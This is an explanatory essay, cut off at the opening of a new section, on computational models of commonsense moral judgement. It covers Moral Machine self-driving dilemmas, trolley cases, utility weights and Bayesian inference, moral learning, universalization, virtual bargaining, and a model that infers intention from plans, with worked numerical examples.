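# Computational models of commonsense moral judgement and their use in self-driving car dilemmas

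## What is a driving dilemma, and what does it mean to model moral judgement?

A driving dilemma is a situation in which a car will harm someone whatever it does and must choose whom. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical example. The brakes of a self-driving car suddenly fail. If the car keeps its course, it kills three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, it kills its own three passengers, a child and two adults. Nobody can warn anyone, and it is certain who dies in each case.

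The example comes from the Moral Machine, a website that collected tens of millions of judgements on two-option driving dilemmas. Cognitive scientists have used such judgements to build mathematical models of how ordinary people decide who should live. The philosophers who first wrote such cases had a rather different purpose.

### From the tram to the car

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track with five workmen on it to a track with one. She compared him with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Each could save five people at the expense of one, but most people want the driver to steer and are appalled by the idea of the judge framing the man. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, described a driver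 whose brakes have failed, and then a version in which the driver faints and a passer-by at a switch must decide whether to turn the trolley. She contrasted this with Transplant, in which a surgeon could cut up one healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs, and Fat Man, in which a person on a footbridge could stop the trolley by shoving a fat man into its path. The philosopher Jason Millar applied this kind of dilemma to self-driving cars with his tunnel problem, in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). A child trips and falls at the mouth of a narrow mountain tunnel, and the car must either run over the child or hit the wall and kill its passenger.

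As Lillehammer explains in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*, the original puzzle is why people judge two cases differently when the death toll is the same. A driving dilemma usually drops the comparison and presents a single case to be judged. Millar asked how the car in his dilemma should react and who should decide. He thought the first question had no obviously correct answer, so designers should not settle it for everybody. He compared the passenger to a patient, who may refuse a treatment that the doctor recommends.

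Robohub's *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die* reports a poll in which about 48% of readers called the tunnel problem easy. The share was similar among those who would have the car drive on (47%) and those who would have it swerve (around 51%). People who answer a poll on a robotics website are not a representative sample of the public. Still, a model of moral judgement has to account for confident people who disagree, and a model with only one answer per dilemma could not do so.

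### Consequentialism, deontology and double effect

Three ideas from moral philosophy recur in the work on these models, and the trolley cases show where they part.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences, or on those of something related to it, such as a general rule. In the view's simplest form, the passer-by should turn the trolley because four more people then live. The person on the footbridge should also push the fat man, and the surgeon should operate, provided that nothing else of importance follows from doing so. Many people take those last two verdicts as a reason to reject the view. Its best-known version is utilitarianism, which counts welfare as the good to be increased.

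Deontology judges a choice by whether it conforms to a moral norm, such as a duty or a right. On the familiar versions, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), some choices are forbidden however much good they would do, and pushing the fat man is one of them. Deontologists disagree about why. Foot argued that our duty to avoid injuring people is stricter than our duty to help them. The tram driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as he can, whereas the judge would be injuring someone in order to help others. Thomson objected that a passer-by at the switch, unlike the driver, would merely let five people die if he did nothing, yet it seemed to her that he may turn the trolley and kill one. Her own account was that rights "trump" utilities, a metaphor she took from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin,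 which means that doing the most good is not enough to justify infringing someone's right. Pushing a man off a bridge infringes one of his rights even if he lands unhurt. Turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself infringe anyone's rights, and it makes an existing threat fall on fewer people.

The doctrine of double effect holds that an agent may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect, foreseen but not intended, even where causing the same harm as a means to the same good end would be wrong. The workman on the side track dies as a side effect, since turning the trolley would have saved the five even if he had stayed at home. The fat man is used as a means, because his body stops the trolley. The doctrine does not excuse every harm that an agent merely foresees. Foot counts merchants who sold poisonous oil for cooking as murderers, even though they wanted only the money. The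 good has to be large enough to justify the harm, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* notes, plausible versions also require the agent to keep the harm as small as possible.

Thomson described a case that challenges explanations of this sort. Suppose the side track loops back towards the five, and only the body of the one workman would stop the trolley from reaching them from behind. The passer-by now does need the workman there to save the five. Thomson thought that an extra bit of track could not make a major moral difference, and that the passer-by may still turn the trolley. If she was right, the distinction between means and side effects cannot fully explain the difference between the switch and footbridge cases.

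These principles do little to settle the case of the car whose brakes have failed. Three people die either way, so a consequentialist who counts lives has no reason to prefer either option, and neither does Foot's driver. The passengers' deaths would be a side effect, since the car does not need them to die in order to miss the pedestrians, but it is hard to see why saving three lives is a proportionate reason to cause three deaths. Breaking the tie requires some other factor, such as the victims' ages, the red signal, or whether a car owes more to the people inside it. People who answer such dilemmas evidently use some such factors, and a model is an attempt to identify them and how much weight each one carries.

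### From a description to a predicted judgement

A computational model of moral judgement takes a description of a case, in a form that can be used for calculation, and predicts a judgement. Kim and colleagues describe each option by the people it would save, and then by those people's features, such as being old or crossing on red. Each feature has a moral weight, which is a number for how much it adds to the value of the outcome. The sum of these weights is the option's utility, which measures how much a given person values that outcome.

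Here is the opening dilemma with weights invented for one imaginary respondent.

| Feature of a saved person | Moral weight | Number saved if the car swerves | Number saved if it keeps its course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a person | 1.0 | 3 | 3 |
| Being a child | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Being elderly | −0.1 | 3 | 0 |
| Crossing on red | −0.1 | 3 | 0 |
| **Utility of the option** | | **2.4** | **3.4** |

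Swerving is worth 2.4 to this respondent and keeping course 3.4. It does not follow that she will always choose to keep course. People hesitate, misread the picture, or answer the same question differently on another day, so the model needs a step that turns a difference in utility into a probability. This step is the choice rule:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−U))

P is the probability that the respondent chooses to swerve, U is the utility of swerving minus the utility of keeping course, and e is the constant 2.718. When U = 0, she values the options equally and P is 0.50. When U = 1, P is 0.73, and when U = 3, it is 0.95. The curve is symmetrical, so our respondent, with U = 2.4 − 3.4 = −1, has a probability of 0.27 of choosing to swerve. Another respondent gives a weight of 0.3 to the elderly and none to the red signal, so he values swerving at 3.9 and keeping course at the same 3.4. His U is 0.5 and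 his P is 0.62. The model can represent their disagreement as a difference in two weights.

Only the difference between the options matters in the formula, so the weight for being a person has no effect in this dilemma, which has three people on each side. Each extra unit of U multiplies the odds of swerving by 2.718. The overall size of the weights reflects how consistent a respondent is. If all of our first respondent's weights were ten times larger, U would be −10. She would still favour the same option, but she would choose to swerve less than once in ten thousand times.

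A model can distinguish between two cases only if its descriptions of them differ. If the descriptions list only who lives and who dies, the switch and footbridge cases are identical, with five people saved and one killed. The model must then give both the same probability, whatever its weights, although people judge them very differently. To tell them apart, the modeller has to add something to the descriptions, such as whether the harm is a means or a side effect.

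### How answers change an estimate of the weights

A modeller can't observe a person's moral weights directly and has to infer them from the person's answers. Kim and colleagues do this by Bayesian inference. The prior is how probable each possible set of weights seems before any answers come in. The choice rule gives the probability of the observed answers under each set of weights. Multiplying these two probabilities, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, which is how probable each set of weights is given the answers.

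We can calculate by hand how likely it is that a respondent gives a child more weight than an adult. We assume that the extra weight is either 1 or 0, with a prior probability of 0.50 for each. The respondent sees a dilemma with one child against one adult, alike in everything but age. The choice rule gives a probability of 0.73 that she saves the child if the extra weight is 1, and 0.50 if it is 0. If she saves the child, the posterior probability that the extra weight is 1 is (0.50 × 0.73) / (0.50 × 0.73 + 0.50 × 0.50) = 0.59, only a little above the prior. It rises to 0.76 after three such answers in a row and 0.87 after five. If she then saves the adult once, it falls to 0.78.

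Real models do this for many weights at once, and each weight can take a continuous range of values instead of two. A Moral Machine session has only thirteen dilemmas, which is little data for estimating so many weights, so the estimates depend heavily on the prior. Kim and colleagues take each respondent's prior from their group and estimate the group's weights from the same answers, which makes the model hierarchical Bayesian.

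### Explaining, predicting and deciding

A model of moral judgement can serve different purposes, and Kim and colleagues pursue three. They offer their model as an account of how the human mind resolves moral dilemmas, test how well it predicts individual people's choices, and present it as a step towards a car with human moral values. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another.

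If a model is meant to explain people's moral judgements, its parts should match something in how people think, because a formula might produce the correct answers in a way that no human mind does. This is why Kim and colleagues also looked at how long respondents took to answer. If people do weigh one utility against another, they should take longer when the two are close. If a model is meant only to predict judgements, it doesn't matter how it reaches its answers, as long as it correctly predicts those that the modeller held back when fitting it. An uninterpretable model that predicted more of them correctly would be better for this purpose.

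A predicted probability, such as 0.27, does not by itself determine how a car should steer. Somebody has to add a rule, for instance that the car takes whichever option most people would probably choose, because answers to dilemmas don't contain that rule, however many are collected. Somebody also has to decide whose weights go into the calculation.

It also brings in normative claims, which are about what is right or what someone should do. "The driver may turn the trolley" is normative, while "most people think the driver may turn the trolley" is descriptive, because it is about what people judge right. Every number so far in this section is descriptive. For example, we could check whether someone "has a probability of 0.27 of choosing to swerve" by asking her often enough. "The car should keep its course" is a normative claim, and whether facts about people's judgements could ever support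 it is disputed.

In these models, "utility" means only what somebody values, although the word sounds utilitarian. A respondent who gives less weight to pedestrians crossing on red, for example, has a utility function but is not a utilitarian. Psychologists have had a similar problem with trolley cases. In Lillehammer's collection, Guy Kahane and Jim Everett argue that some of the lay answers researchers label "utilitarian" are only tenuously connected to what philosophers mean by the word.

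Thomson's change of view about the switch case shows that one kind of claim can change without the other. In 1985 she reported what people said about her cases and built her theory of rights largely to fit their answers. By 2008, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she had come to think that it would be wrong for the passer-by to turn the trolley, and that people who find it permissible have not reflected enough. She did not need a new survey to change her view. Most people's answers about the switch could stay the same, and a model fitted to those answers would still predict them just as well.

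## How do the models represent harm and concern for other people?

Kim and colleagues attach moral weights to kinds of people, such as children or pedestrians crossing on red. Their method grew out of a theory unrelated to cars. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum developed that theory in *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (2017) to explain how children learn how much to care about different people, and how a whole society's values can shift.

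The theory treats harm as a loss of welfare. It assigns each person a number, R, for how well off they are in a given state of the world, and an act harms someone if it lowers their R. Welfare can include liberty, income and knowledge as well as pleasure and pain, all measured on one scale. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues admit this is a simplification, since people sometimes act as if one kind of value can't be traded for another.

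### From a selfish agent to a caring one

The simplest agent in the theory is at level 0 and values only her own welfare, so her utility is just her own R. If an act affects two other people and leaves her alone, she has no basis for preferring either of them. A level-1 agent also values the welfare of others:

U¹ᵢ = (1 − γ) U⁰ᵢ + γ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ U⁰ⱼ

Here U⁰ᵢ is the agent's own level-0 utility, and the sum is over everyone else. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much other people's welfare counts relative to her own. The number αᵢⱼ (alpha), also between 0 and 1, is how much she cares about person j in particular.

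As an illustration, suppose that Anna has a γ of 0.4 and would lose 1 unit of welfare by helping another person gain 5. If the other person is a stranger with an α of 0.2, helping has a utility of 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. If he is her brother, with an α of 0.7, it has a utility of 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0.7 × 5 = 0.8. Doing nothing has a utility of 0. Under the choice rule, she helps the stranger with a probability of 0.45 and her brother with a probability of 0.69. She would be indifferent about helping someone with an α of 0.3.

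Harm to others enters the same sum with a minus sign. An act that took 5 units from Anna's brother would lower her utility by 1.4, while the same loss to the stranger would lower it by only 0.4. If an act might turn out in several ways, the model multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If Anna's help had a 50% chance of reaching her brother, its expected utility would fall from 0.8 to 0.1.

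The theory's choice rule also has a parameter, β (beta), which multiplies the utilities and sets how reliably an agent chooses the better option. The probabilities above assume that β is 1. With β at 5, the value in the published simulations, Anna would help the stranger with probability 0.27 and her brother with probability 0.98. With β at 0, she would choose at random.

The utilities are recursive, meaning one person's utility can include another's. A level-2 agent values other people's level-1 utilities, so she gives some weight to whatever her brother, for example, cares about, including his friends' welfare. The simulations go no higher than level 1.

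### Six principles instead of a list of names

If Anna had a separate α for each person she knew, she would have no attitude at all towards somebody she had just met. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore derive the α values from six principles, each of which is a kind of relationship that can carry moral obligation:

- self
- kin
- in-group, meaning any shared affiliation that a culture treats as morally relevant, such as nationality or religion
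- all people
- direct reciprocity, which holds between particular people who cooperate, such as friends and neighbours
- indirect reciprocity, which holds between members of a wider cooperative community, such as friends of friends

An agent's moral theory, in the sense used here, is the set of weights she puts on these six. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The weight on self fixes γ, which is 1 minus that weight. For any other person, the model adds up the weights of the principles that apply:

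αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σₚ wᵢᵖ fᵖ(i, j)

The weight of principle p is wᵢᵖ, and fᵖ(i, j) is 1 if that relationship holds between i and j and 0 if it does not. The extra term φᵢⱼ (phi) is a personal attachment to j that the principles don't account for. This is one way in which Anna could arrive at her two values of α:

| Source of concern | Anna's weight | Counts towards the stranger | Counts towards her brother |
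|---|---|---|---|
| Self | 0.60 | – | – |
| All people | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Kin | 0.15 | – | 0.15 |
| In-group | 0.05 | – | 0.05 |
| Direct reciprocity | 0 | – | – |
| Indirect reciprocity | 0 | – | – |
| Personal attachment (φ) | | 0 | 0.30 |
| **α** | | **0.20** | **0.70** |

Driving dilemmas leave out most of these relationships, such as whether someone on the road is the respondent's brother, and Kim and colleagues use features like age instead.

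### Learning other people's values from a few observations

A child sees only a few decisions, mostly by her own family, and has to work out from them how people in general value one another. In a society of 20 people there are 380 separate α values, one for each person's concern for each of the others. A newcomer adds 40 more, which the child cannot infer from what she has seen. If each person instead has six weights on principles, there are far fewer values to learn, and they carry over to new cases. A child who has watched Anna make sacrifices for one brother can guess how Anna would treat a second brother the child has never met.

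Group norms further reduce the evidence needed. The learner assumes that each person's weights are normally distributed around their group's average, and she estimates the individuals' weights and the average together, so she can learn about the rest of the group from what one member does. Pooling evidence this way makes sense for principles but not for persons, because people in one culture may all value their own siblings highly without caring about each other's.

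Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this kind of learning in a simulated society of 20 agents, in two groups of ten, where every agent had one relative. In some decisions an agent could accept a loss to give another agent a larger benefit, and in others it chose which of two agents would receive a benefit. The sizes of the losses and benefits varied at random, so no two decisions were alike. The learner could see who was related to whom and who belonged to which group, but had to infer who had a reciprocal relationship. It mostly observed its own relative and group.

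The learner soon estimated the values of its relative and its group well. It quickly identified the members of the wider cooperative community, but was slower and less accurate at detecting reciprocity between particular pairs, which was rare. After 2,000 observations, its estimates of the other group's values were still quite uncertain. More data of the same kind would improve them only slowly, because so little of it concerned outsiders.

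### How a learner's own values change

Knowing what other people value doesn't settle what a learner will value herself. The theory gives her two motives for adjusting her own weights.

External alignment is the wish to share the values of the people one cares about. For each other person, the model adds up the squared differences between the learner's weight on each principle and that person's, then multiplies the sum by α, which measures how much the learner cares about that person. The learner chooses the weights that minimise the total across all these people. Those weights are an average of other people's weights, in which each person counts in proportion to α. A small child may start out attached only to her mother, and so copy her mother's weights. If the mother puts weight on the in-group, the child begins to care about its other members, and their weights enter her average too. In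 the simulations, learners strongly attached to a caregiver ended up with the caregiver's values, while those weakly attached moved towards the average of their group.

Internal alignment is the wish to have principles that fit one's feelings about particular people. For each person, the model squares the gap between how much the learner values them, attachment included, and the value that follows from her principles alone. Suppose that a member of the simulated society puts a weight of 0.05 on all people, and that no other principle of hers covers the ten members of the other group. If she forms an attachment of 0.50 to one of them, she values that person at 0.55, of which her principles account for only 0.05. Raising her weight on all people narrows this gap but opens smaller gaps for the other nine, whose value under her principles would then exceed her feelings for them. The best compromise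 is a weight of 0.10, which doubles the concern for every outsider that follows from her principles. She can lower her in-group weight by 0.05 to keep her concern for her own group unchanged.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a runaway slave, conflicts with the values he grew up with. They also imagine a father with homophobic views who learns that his child is gay. He might put more weight on all people, but he could also remove the inconsistency by making an exception for his child or loving the child less. The model as they ran it allows only the change in weights.

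They then simulated many generations, with each generation learning from the decisions of the last. The agents began with parochial values, caring mainly about kin and in-group. What happened next depended on how many of them formed an attachment to someone besides their caregiver, and to whom:

| Share of each generation forming a new attachment | Attachments formed at random | Attachments mostly to people they often met |
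|---|---|---|
| 5% | Very little change | Almost no change |
| 25% | Impartial values dominant after three generations | Impartial values overtook parochial ones after about ten |

When the modellers turned off internal alignment, the values hardly changed at any level of attachment. A moral exemplar, an admired figure with impartial values, could shift a society's values within a generation through external alignment, but the shift stopped growing unless later generations kept learning from the exemplar. A society that began with impartial values kept them even when its members formed attachments mainly within their own groups. The article calls this a "moral ratchet effect".

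All of these results come from simulations that were not fitted to human data, and some follow almost directly from the assumptions. Averaging the values of parochial people can't produce an impartial person, so something other than external alignment had to bring about the change. The ratchet holds because someone who already values everybody has no inconsistency to resolve when she befriends a neighbour, and because the societies in that simulation formed only positive attachments. In a separate simulation of a single learner, hatred of one individual was enough to narrow an impartial moral theory. The model shows that a few simple motives could produce both stable and fast-changing values, but it would take historical and psychological evidence to establish whether real attitudes changed for these reasons.

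### What if everyone felt free to do that?

A model that uses a weighted sum of people's welfare can also include moral rules. In an appendix, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues subtract a penalty from an agent's utility when an act breaks a rule, including rules about what the agent intends. But a penalty doesn't explain where a rule came from or why people sometimes think breaking it is fine. Several of the same researchers have since looked for an explanation in contractualism, the family of moral theories in which an act is permissible if the people it affects would agree to it.

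In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) propose that when people ask "What if everybody did that?", they consider what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do it. If they imagined everyone actually doing it, they would have to conclude that becoming a dentist is wrong, since a society made up only of dentists would collapse. But few people want to be dentists, so no harm results if everyone feels free to become one.

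In the main story, 20 holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. A few people can use it without harm, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version the others aren't interested in catching more fish, while in the other they would all like to but hold back out of concern for the lake. In both versions John gains and nobody loses, so any level-1 agent who gives some weight to her own welfare would put the same positive utility on using the hook in his place, whatever weights she puts on other people. Yet 76% of participants found his act acceptable when the others weren't interested, and only 44% when they were.

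The universalization model compares two hypothetical worlds. In one, nobody uses the hook. In the other, everybody who would like to use it does:

P(acceptable) = 1/(1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + b))

U(0) is the total welfare if nobody acts, and n is the number of people who would act if they felt free to. The constant τ (tau) sets how strongly the difference affects the judgement, and b is a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. This is still a logistic choice rule applied to summed welfare, but it uses the welfare of a hypothetical world, whereas a standard consequentialist calculation would use the world that John's act will actually bring about.

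Levine and colleagues also tested whether participants were simply taking the others' restraint as a sign that a norm forbade the hook. In this version, all the others refused to use the hook out of commitment to traditional fishing, and the only thing that varied was whether heavy use would destroy the fish. John's act was acceptable to 93% of participants when there was no danger to the fish and to 51% when there was. In another version, John ran a tour boat, so losing the fish would not have hurt him. The number of interested fishermen still mattered about as much, which suggests that participants were considering everybody's welfare, not only John's.

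Not everybody reasons this way. When participants judged the story repeatedly with different numbers of interested people, 55% always approved, 18% always disapproved, and only 27% changed their answer. The researchers fitted the formula to the judgements of this 27%. They had also excluded half of the original 700 participants for failing control questions. Children aged four to eleven also showed the effect, though about four in five gave the same verdict on both versions of a story. The experiments are good evidence that some people universalize in cases designed to reveal it.

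### What would the other person agree to?

The same approach can explain when people will set aside an existing rule. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) propose that people use virtual bargaining, in which they imagine the agreement that those affected would reach if they could negotiate. In their experiments, a wealthy stranger offers Hank money to damage a neighbour's property, for instance by painting the house blue. Hank has to decide without asking the neighbour.

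Participants were more likely to accept the damage when the stranger offered more money, and less likely when a separate group had demanded more compensation for that kind of damage. A strict rule against touching other people's property would predict neither effect, but adding up everyone's welfare would predict both, so Levine and colleagues also asked how much Hank should pay the neighbour. Many participants chose half the money, and many others chose roughly the amount needed to compensate him. Two people bargaining might plausibly agree on either amount.

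A second experiment separated bargaining from concern for welfare more sharply. Hank is offered a million dollars to paint the house of Steve, a stranger whose name he picked from the phone book. He has also read about Carol, another stranger, whose house somebody else painted by mistake. If Hank takes the offer, Steve and Carol will have suffered the same harm and will have the same relationship to him, so a level-1 Hank would have equal reason to give money to each. A Hank who wanted to do the most good would give the money to charity. Of 163 participants, 42% thought he should take the offer and pay only Steve, 10% thought he should pay both, none thought he should pay only Carol, and fewer than 2% chose charity.

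The weighted sum leaves out Steve's claim on Hank, which Carol lacks. That claim may not come from bargaining, since a plain duty to compensate people for damage one has done would also favour Steve. Levine and colleagues note that a theory on which people pay to avoid the victim's anger predicts the same result. A third experiment provides better evidence for bargaining. In it, the neighbour was either a reasonable person who would probably agree or an unreasonable one who would refuse even a deal that left him better off. Participants were more likely to approve of painting the house and sharing the money if he was reasonable. The difference was inconclusive in a first sample of 145 but clear in a second of 582. However, the unreasonable neighbour was also described as very protective of his house, so participants may have thought he had more to lose.

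Many participants were strict rule-followers here too. In the first experiment, 59.7% rejected every offer they saw, and in the second, 42% thought Hank should turn the stranger away.

Driving dilemmas also contain a rule, the pedestrian signal. A model with one fixed weight for crossing on red lowers a pedestrian's value by the same amount whether he dashed into traffic or crossed because the signal was stuck. Someone who reasons by agreement would want to know which it was, since other road users would probably allow an exception for a stuck signal. The Moral Machine's pictures omit these details, so the answers can't show how many people reason this way.

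### Are rules and sums shortcuts to agreement?

Imagining a negotiation takes effort, and with many people involved it soon becomes impossible. Universalization is also demanding. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) classes it as a slow form of thinking that needs a lot of information. Resource rational contractualism is a general theory of how people deal with this difficulty. It holds that the ideal is whatever agreement would benefit everyone affected, and that people approximate it with whatever method their resources allow. Following a rule takes little effort and is usually good enough, calculating consequences takes more, and simulating a bargain is worth the effort when a case is unusual. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, have begun to turn the theory into a probabilistic model. *Resource Rational Contractualism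 Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) recommends the theory for AI systems, and defines a contract as an agreement that people enter freely because each expects to do better than under their best alternative.

That definition brings in bargaining power, because someone with a good alternative can hold out for more. Yet many people think resources should be divided equally. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman suggest in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions* that people's judgements about how to divide resources depend on whether bargaining drives the interaction. If they are right, a theory of moral judgement also has to explain how people recognise which situations call for bargaining.

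The idea that rules are shortcuts is compatible with ideals other than agreement. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) also treats the main ethical theories as efficient strategies for minds with limited resources, but its ideal is the sum of welfare over everyone affected and all future time, with later welfare counting for less. A person who usually follows rules and occasionally breaks them fits either account. To tell the two apart, an experiment needs cases where the act that produces the most total welfare differs from the one people would be most likely to agree on, as when Hank had to choose between Steve and a charity.

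## How do the models represent intention, causation and blame?

Thomson's loop track is a problem for any model that only adds up people's welfare. Throwing the switch saves five people and kills one whether or not the side track loops back, so the sum is the same. Yet people judge throwing the switch less permissible on the loop track, where the five survive only if the trolley hits the one man. To predict this difference, a model has to represent how the death comes about and what the agent meant to happen.

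### Grammar or aversion?

John Mikhail compared moral judgement to grammar in *Universal moral grammar* (2007). Speakers can tell that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks, and Mikhail argued that people judge harmful acts in a similar way. They first unconsciously work out the structure of what happened: which act caused which effect, which effects were harmful, and whether the agent brought about each harm as an end, a means or a side effect. They then apply rules to this structure, including a ban on battery (deliberately striking someone who has not consented) and the doctrine of double effect. The collision on the loop track is battery because the agent uses it as a means, while the collision on the side track is a side effect that the lives saved can justify.

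In separate articles published in 2013, Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett proposed a rival account without such rules. It draws on research into learning from reward and punishment, which holds that people can evaluate an action either by predicting its outcomes and valuing those, or by attaching a value to the action itself based on how similar actions have turned out before. Parents punish children for hitting people, so hitting comes to feel bad in itself, and the feeling persists even when pushing a man off a footbridge would save five lives. Throwing a switch doesn't have this history of punishment. When the two evaluations conflict, the stronger one determines the judgement.

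The aversion account explains the difference between the switch and the footbridge well. The loop track is harder to explain, because the agent throws the same switch as on the side track. A defender could reply that planning to hit someone is itself a kind of action that people can be averse to. But then the account, like Mikhail's, needs a way to tell which effects are part of an agent's plan.

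### A test for what an agent intends

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) puts such a test into mathematical form. It uses an influence diagram, a graph of an agent's decisions, the events they cause and the utilities that result. In the side-track case, the only decision is whether to throw the switch. An arrow leads from this decision to the track the trolley takes, and arrows lead from there to whether it hits the five people and whether it hits the one man. The collisions are linked in turn to deaths, and the deaths to the agent's utilities.

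The first step is to find the best plan, σ*, which is the plan with the highest expected utility:

σ* = the σ that maximises Σ P(ζ | σ) U(ζ)

Here ζ (zeta) is one complete way events could turn out, P(ζ | σ) is its probability if the agent follows plan σ, and U(ζ) is its total utility. The second step picks out the foreseen outcome, which is the ζ with the highest product of utility and probability under the best plan. It is a single, optimistic course of events and contains no backup plans.

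The third step separates what the agent intends from what she only foresees. The modeller removes part of the diagram and works out the best plan again. If the plan changes, the agent intended that part of the outcome. Sometimes the plan changes only when the modeller removes several parts together, and then the agent intended the smallest set of parts whose removal changes the plan. Anything else in the foreseen outcome is a side effect.

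We can run the test by hand by assuming the agent values each life at 1. The model also includes a small penalty, here 0.1, for departing from the default of doing nothing.

| Track | What the test removes | Value of throwing the switch | Value of doing nothing | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Nothing | 4.9 | 1 | Throw |
| Side | The man's being hit and killed | 4.9 | 0 | Throw |
| Side | What happens to the five | −0.1 | 1 | Do nothing |
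| Loop | Nothing | 4.9 | 1 | Throw |
| Loop | The man's being hit, and so his death | −0.1 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Loop | Only the man's death | 4.9 | 0 | Throw |

On the side track, the agent would throw the switch even if the man were not there, so his death is a side effect. She would not throw it if the five people were not there, so she intends to save them. On the loop track, only hitting the man can stop the trolley. Without the collision, the five would die whether or not she threw the switch, so throwing it would be wasted effort. She therefore intends the trolley to hit him, but she doesn't intend his death, because he would stop the trolley just as well if he survived.

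Foot had already discussed that last kind of distinction in 1967. In one of her examples, a fat man blocks the exit of a cave, and the explorers trapped inside use dynamite to get out. They could claim that they wanted only to blow him to pieces, not to kill him, and she thought supporters of double effect would rightly reject the claim. The 2015 model avoids the problem because it tests whether the agent intended any harm, and being hit by a trolley counts as harm. But the modeller has to decide which events count as harm, because the diagram doesn't specify that.

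The removal test also covers plans with several steps. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues imagine one person on the main track, five on a side track, and an empty second side track that branches off the first and has its own switch. The best plan is to throw both switches, so that nobody dies. Judged alone, the first throw looks like trading five lives for one, because it sends the trolley towards the five. By the removal test, the agent intends to save both the one person and the five. The researchers expected people to find the first throw permissible, but left the experiment for later.

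### From inferred intention to permissibility

The model uses Bayesian inference to represent how an observer guesses an agent's values from the agent's actions. For example, a man who turns a trolley away from two strangers and towards his brother may believe that all lives count equally, or he may want his brother dead. The model starts with a prior over possible kinds of agent, then discards those who would not have acted as the man did.

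With the published parameters, there is a 10% chance that the agent wants as many people as possible to die. If she doesn't, there is a separate 5% chance for each track that she wants the people on it dead. A random error also multiplies the value she puts on each group, so an agent who wants everyone to live still values one stranger above five about one time in six. Suppose there are five strangers on the main track and one on the side track, and the observer sees her throw the switch. If we ignore the small penalty for throwing it, the calculation is as follows.

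| What the agent wants | Prior probability | Probability that she throws the switch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone to live | 0.812 | 0.83 | 0.677 |
| The five to live and the one to die | 0.043 | 1 | 0.043 |
| The five to die and the one to live | 0.043 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone to die | 0.102 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| **Total** | **1** | | **0.737** |

An agent who wants the five to live and the one to die has two sufficient reasons to throw the switch. Removing either outcome alone would not change her plan, but removing both would, so she intends both. An agent who wants everyone to die throws the switch only when the random error makes the one death appeal to her more than the five. She then intends the one death. The probability that an agent who threw the switch intended harm is (0.043 + 0.017) / 0.737 = 0.08.

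The model then combines this probability, H, with the number of lives saved minus the number lost, L:

P(permissible) = w / (1 + e^(−7(0.3 − H))) + (1 − w) / (1 + e^(−0.3L))

The weight w is 0.8, so inferred intention counts for four times as much as the balance of lives. In our case, H is 0.08 and L is 4. Before weighting, the intention part is 0.82 and the lives part is 0.77. Their weighted sum gives a probability of 0.81 that an observer finds the act permissible.

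If the agent instead turns the trolley away from one stranger and towards five, L is −4. H rises to 0.49, because someone who wished everybody well would rarely do this. The probability of finding the act permissible drops to 0.22. The number of lives affects this probability mainly through what the choice reveals about the agent, and has only a small direct effect.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave them stories in which a man called Hank throws the switch. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, in 11 combinations. Participants answered yes or no to whether the act was permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order to save those on the main track. They also used a slider to rate whether Hank believed that all lives should be valued equally or that only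 loved ones should be valued.

Participants found the act more permissible the more people it saved and the fewer it killed. They were less willing to let Hank kill his brother than a stranger, and less willing to let him save his brother as the number of strangers killed as a result grew. In all 11 combinations, they inferred more often that he had acted to save than to kill. Their slider ratings suggested that they thought Hank favoured loved ones if he saved his brother, and valued lives equally if he killed him. To capture this, the model gives Hank a 55% chance of following a norm of favouring loved ones, in which case his brother counts as much as 30 strangers.

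The model's predictions correlated with the averaged answers at 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. A version with three free parameters instead of five reached 0.95. But the researchers fitted the parameters to the same answers, so the correlation doesn't measure how well the model would predict new ones. A bigger limitation is that all 11 combinations use the ordinary side track. The experiment tested how people infer Hank's wishes from whom he saves, but not how they distinguish means from side effects. For the loop track, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues rely on earlier research showing that people are less permissive there. If hitting the man counts as intended harm, H in their formula is close to 1, and the probability of finding the act permissible falls from 0.81 on the side track to 0.16 on the loop. Testing whether people's approval drops that far would require an experiment with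 loop tracks.

### Reading intention from effort

Participants learn what happens in the trolley stories from words, but witnesses to a real collision have to work out who caused what, and who meant it, from the movement they see.

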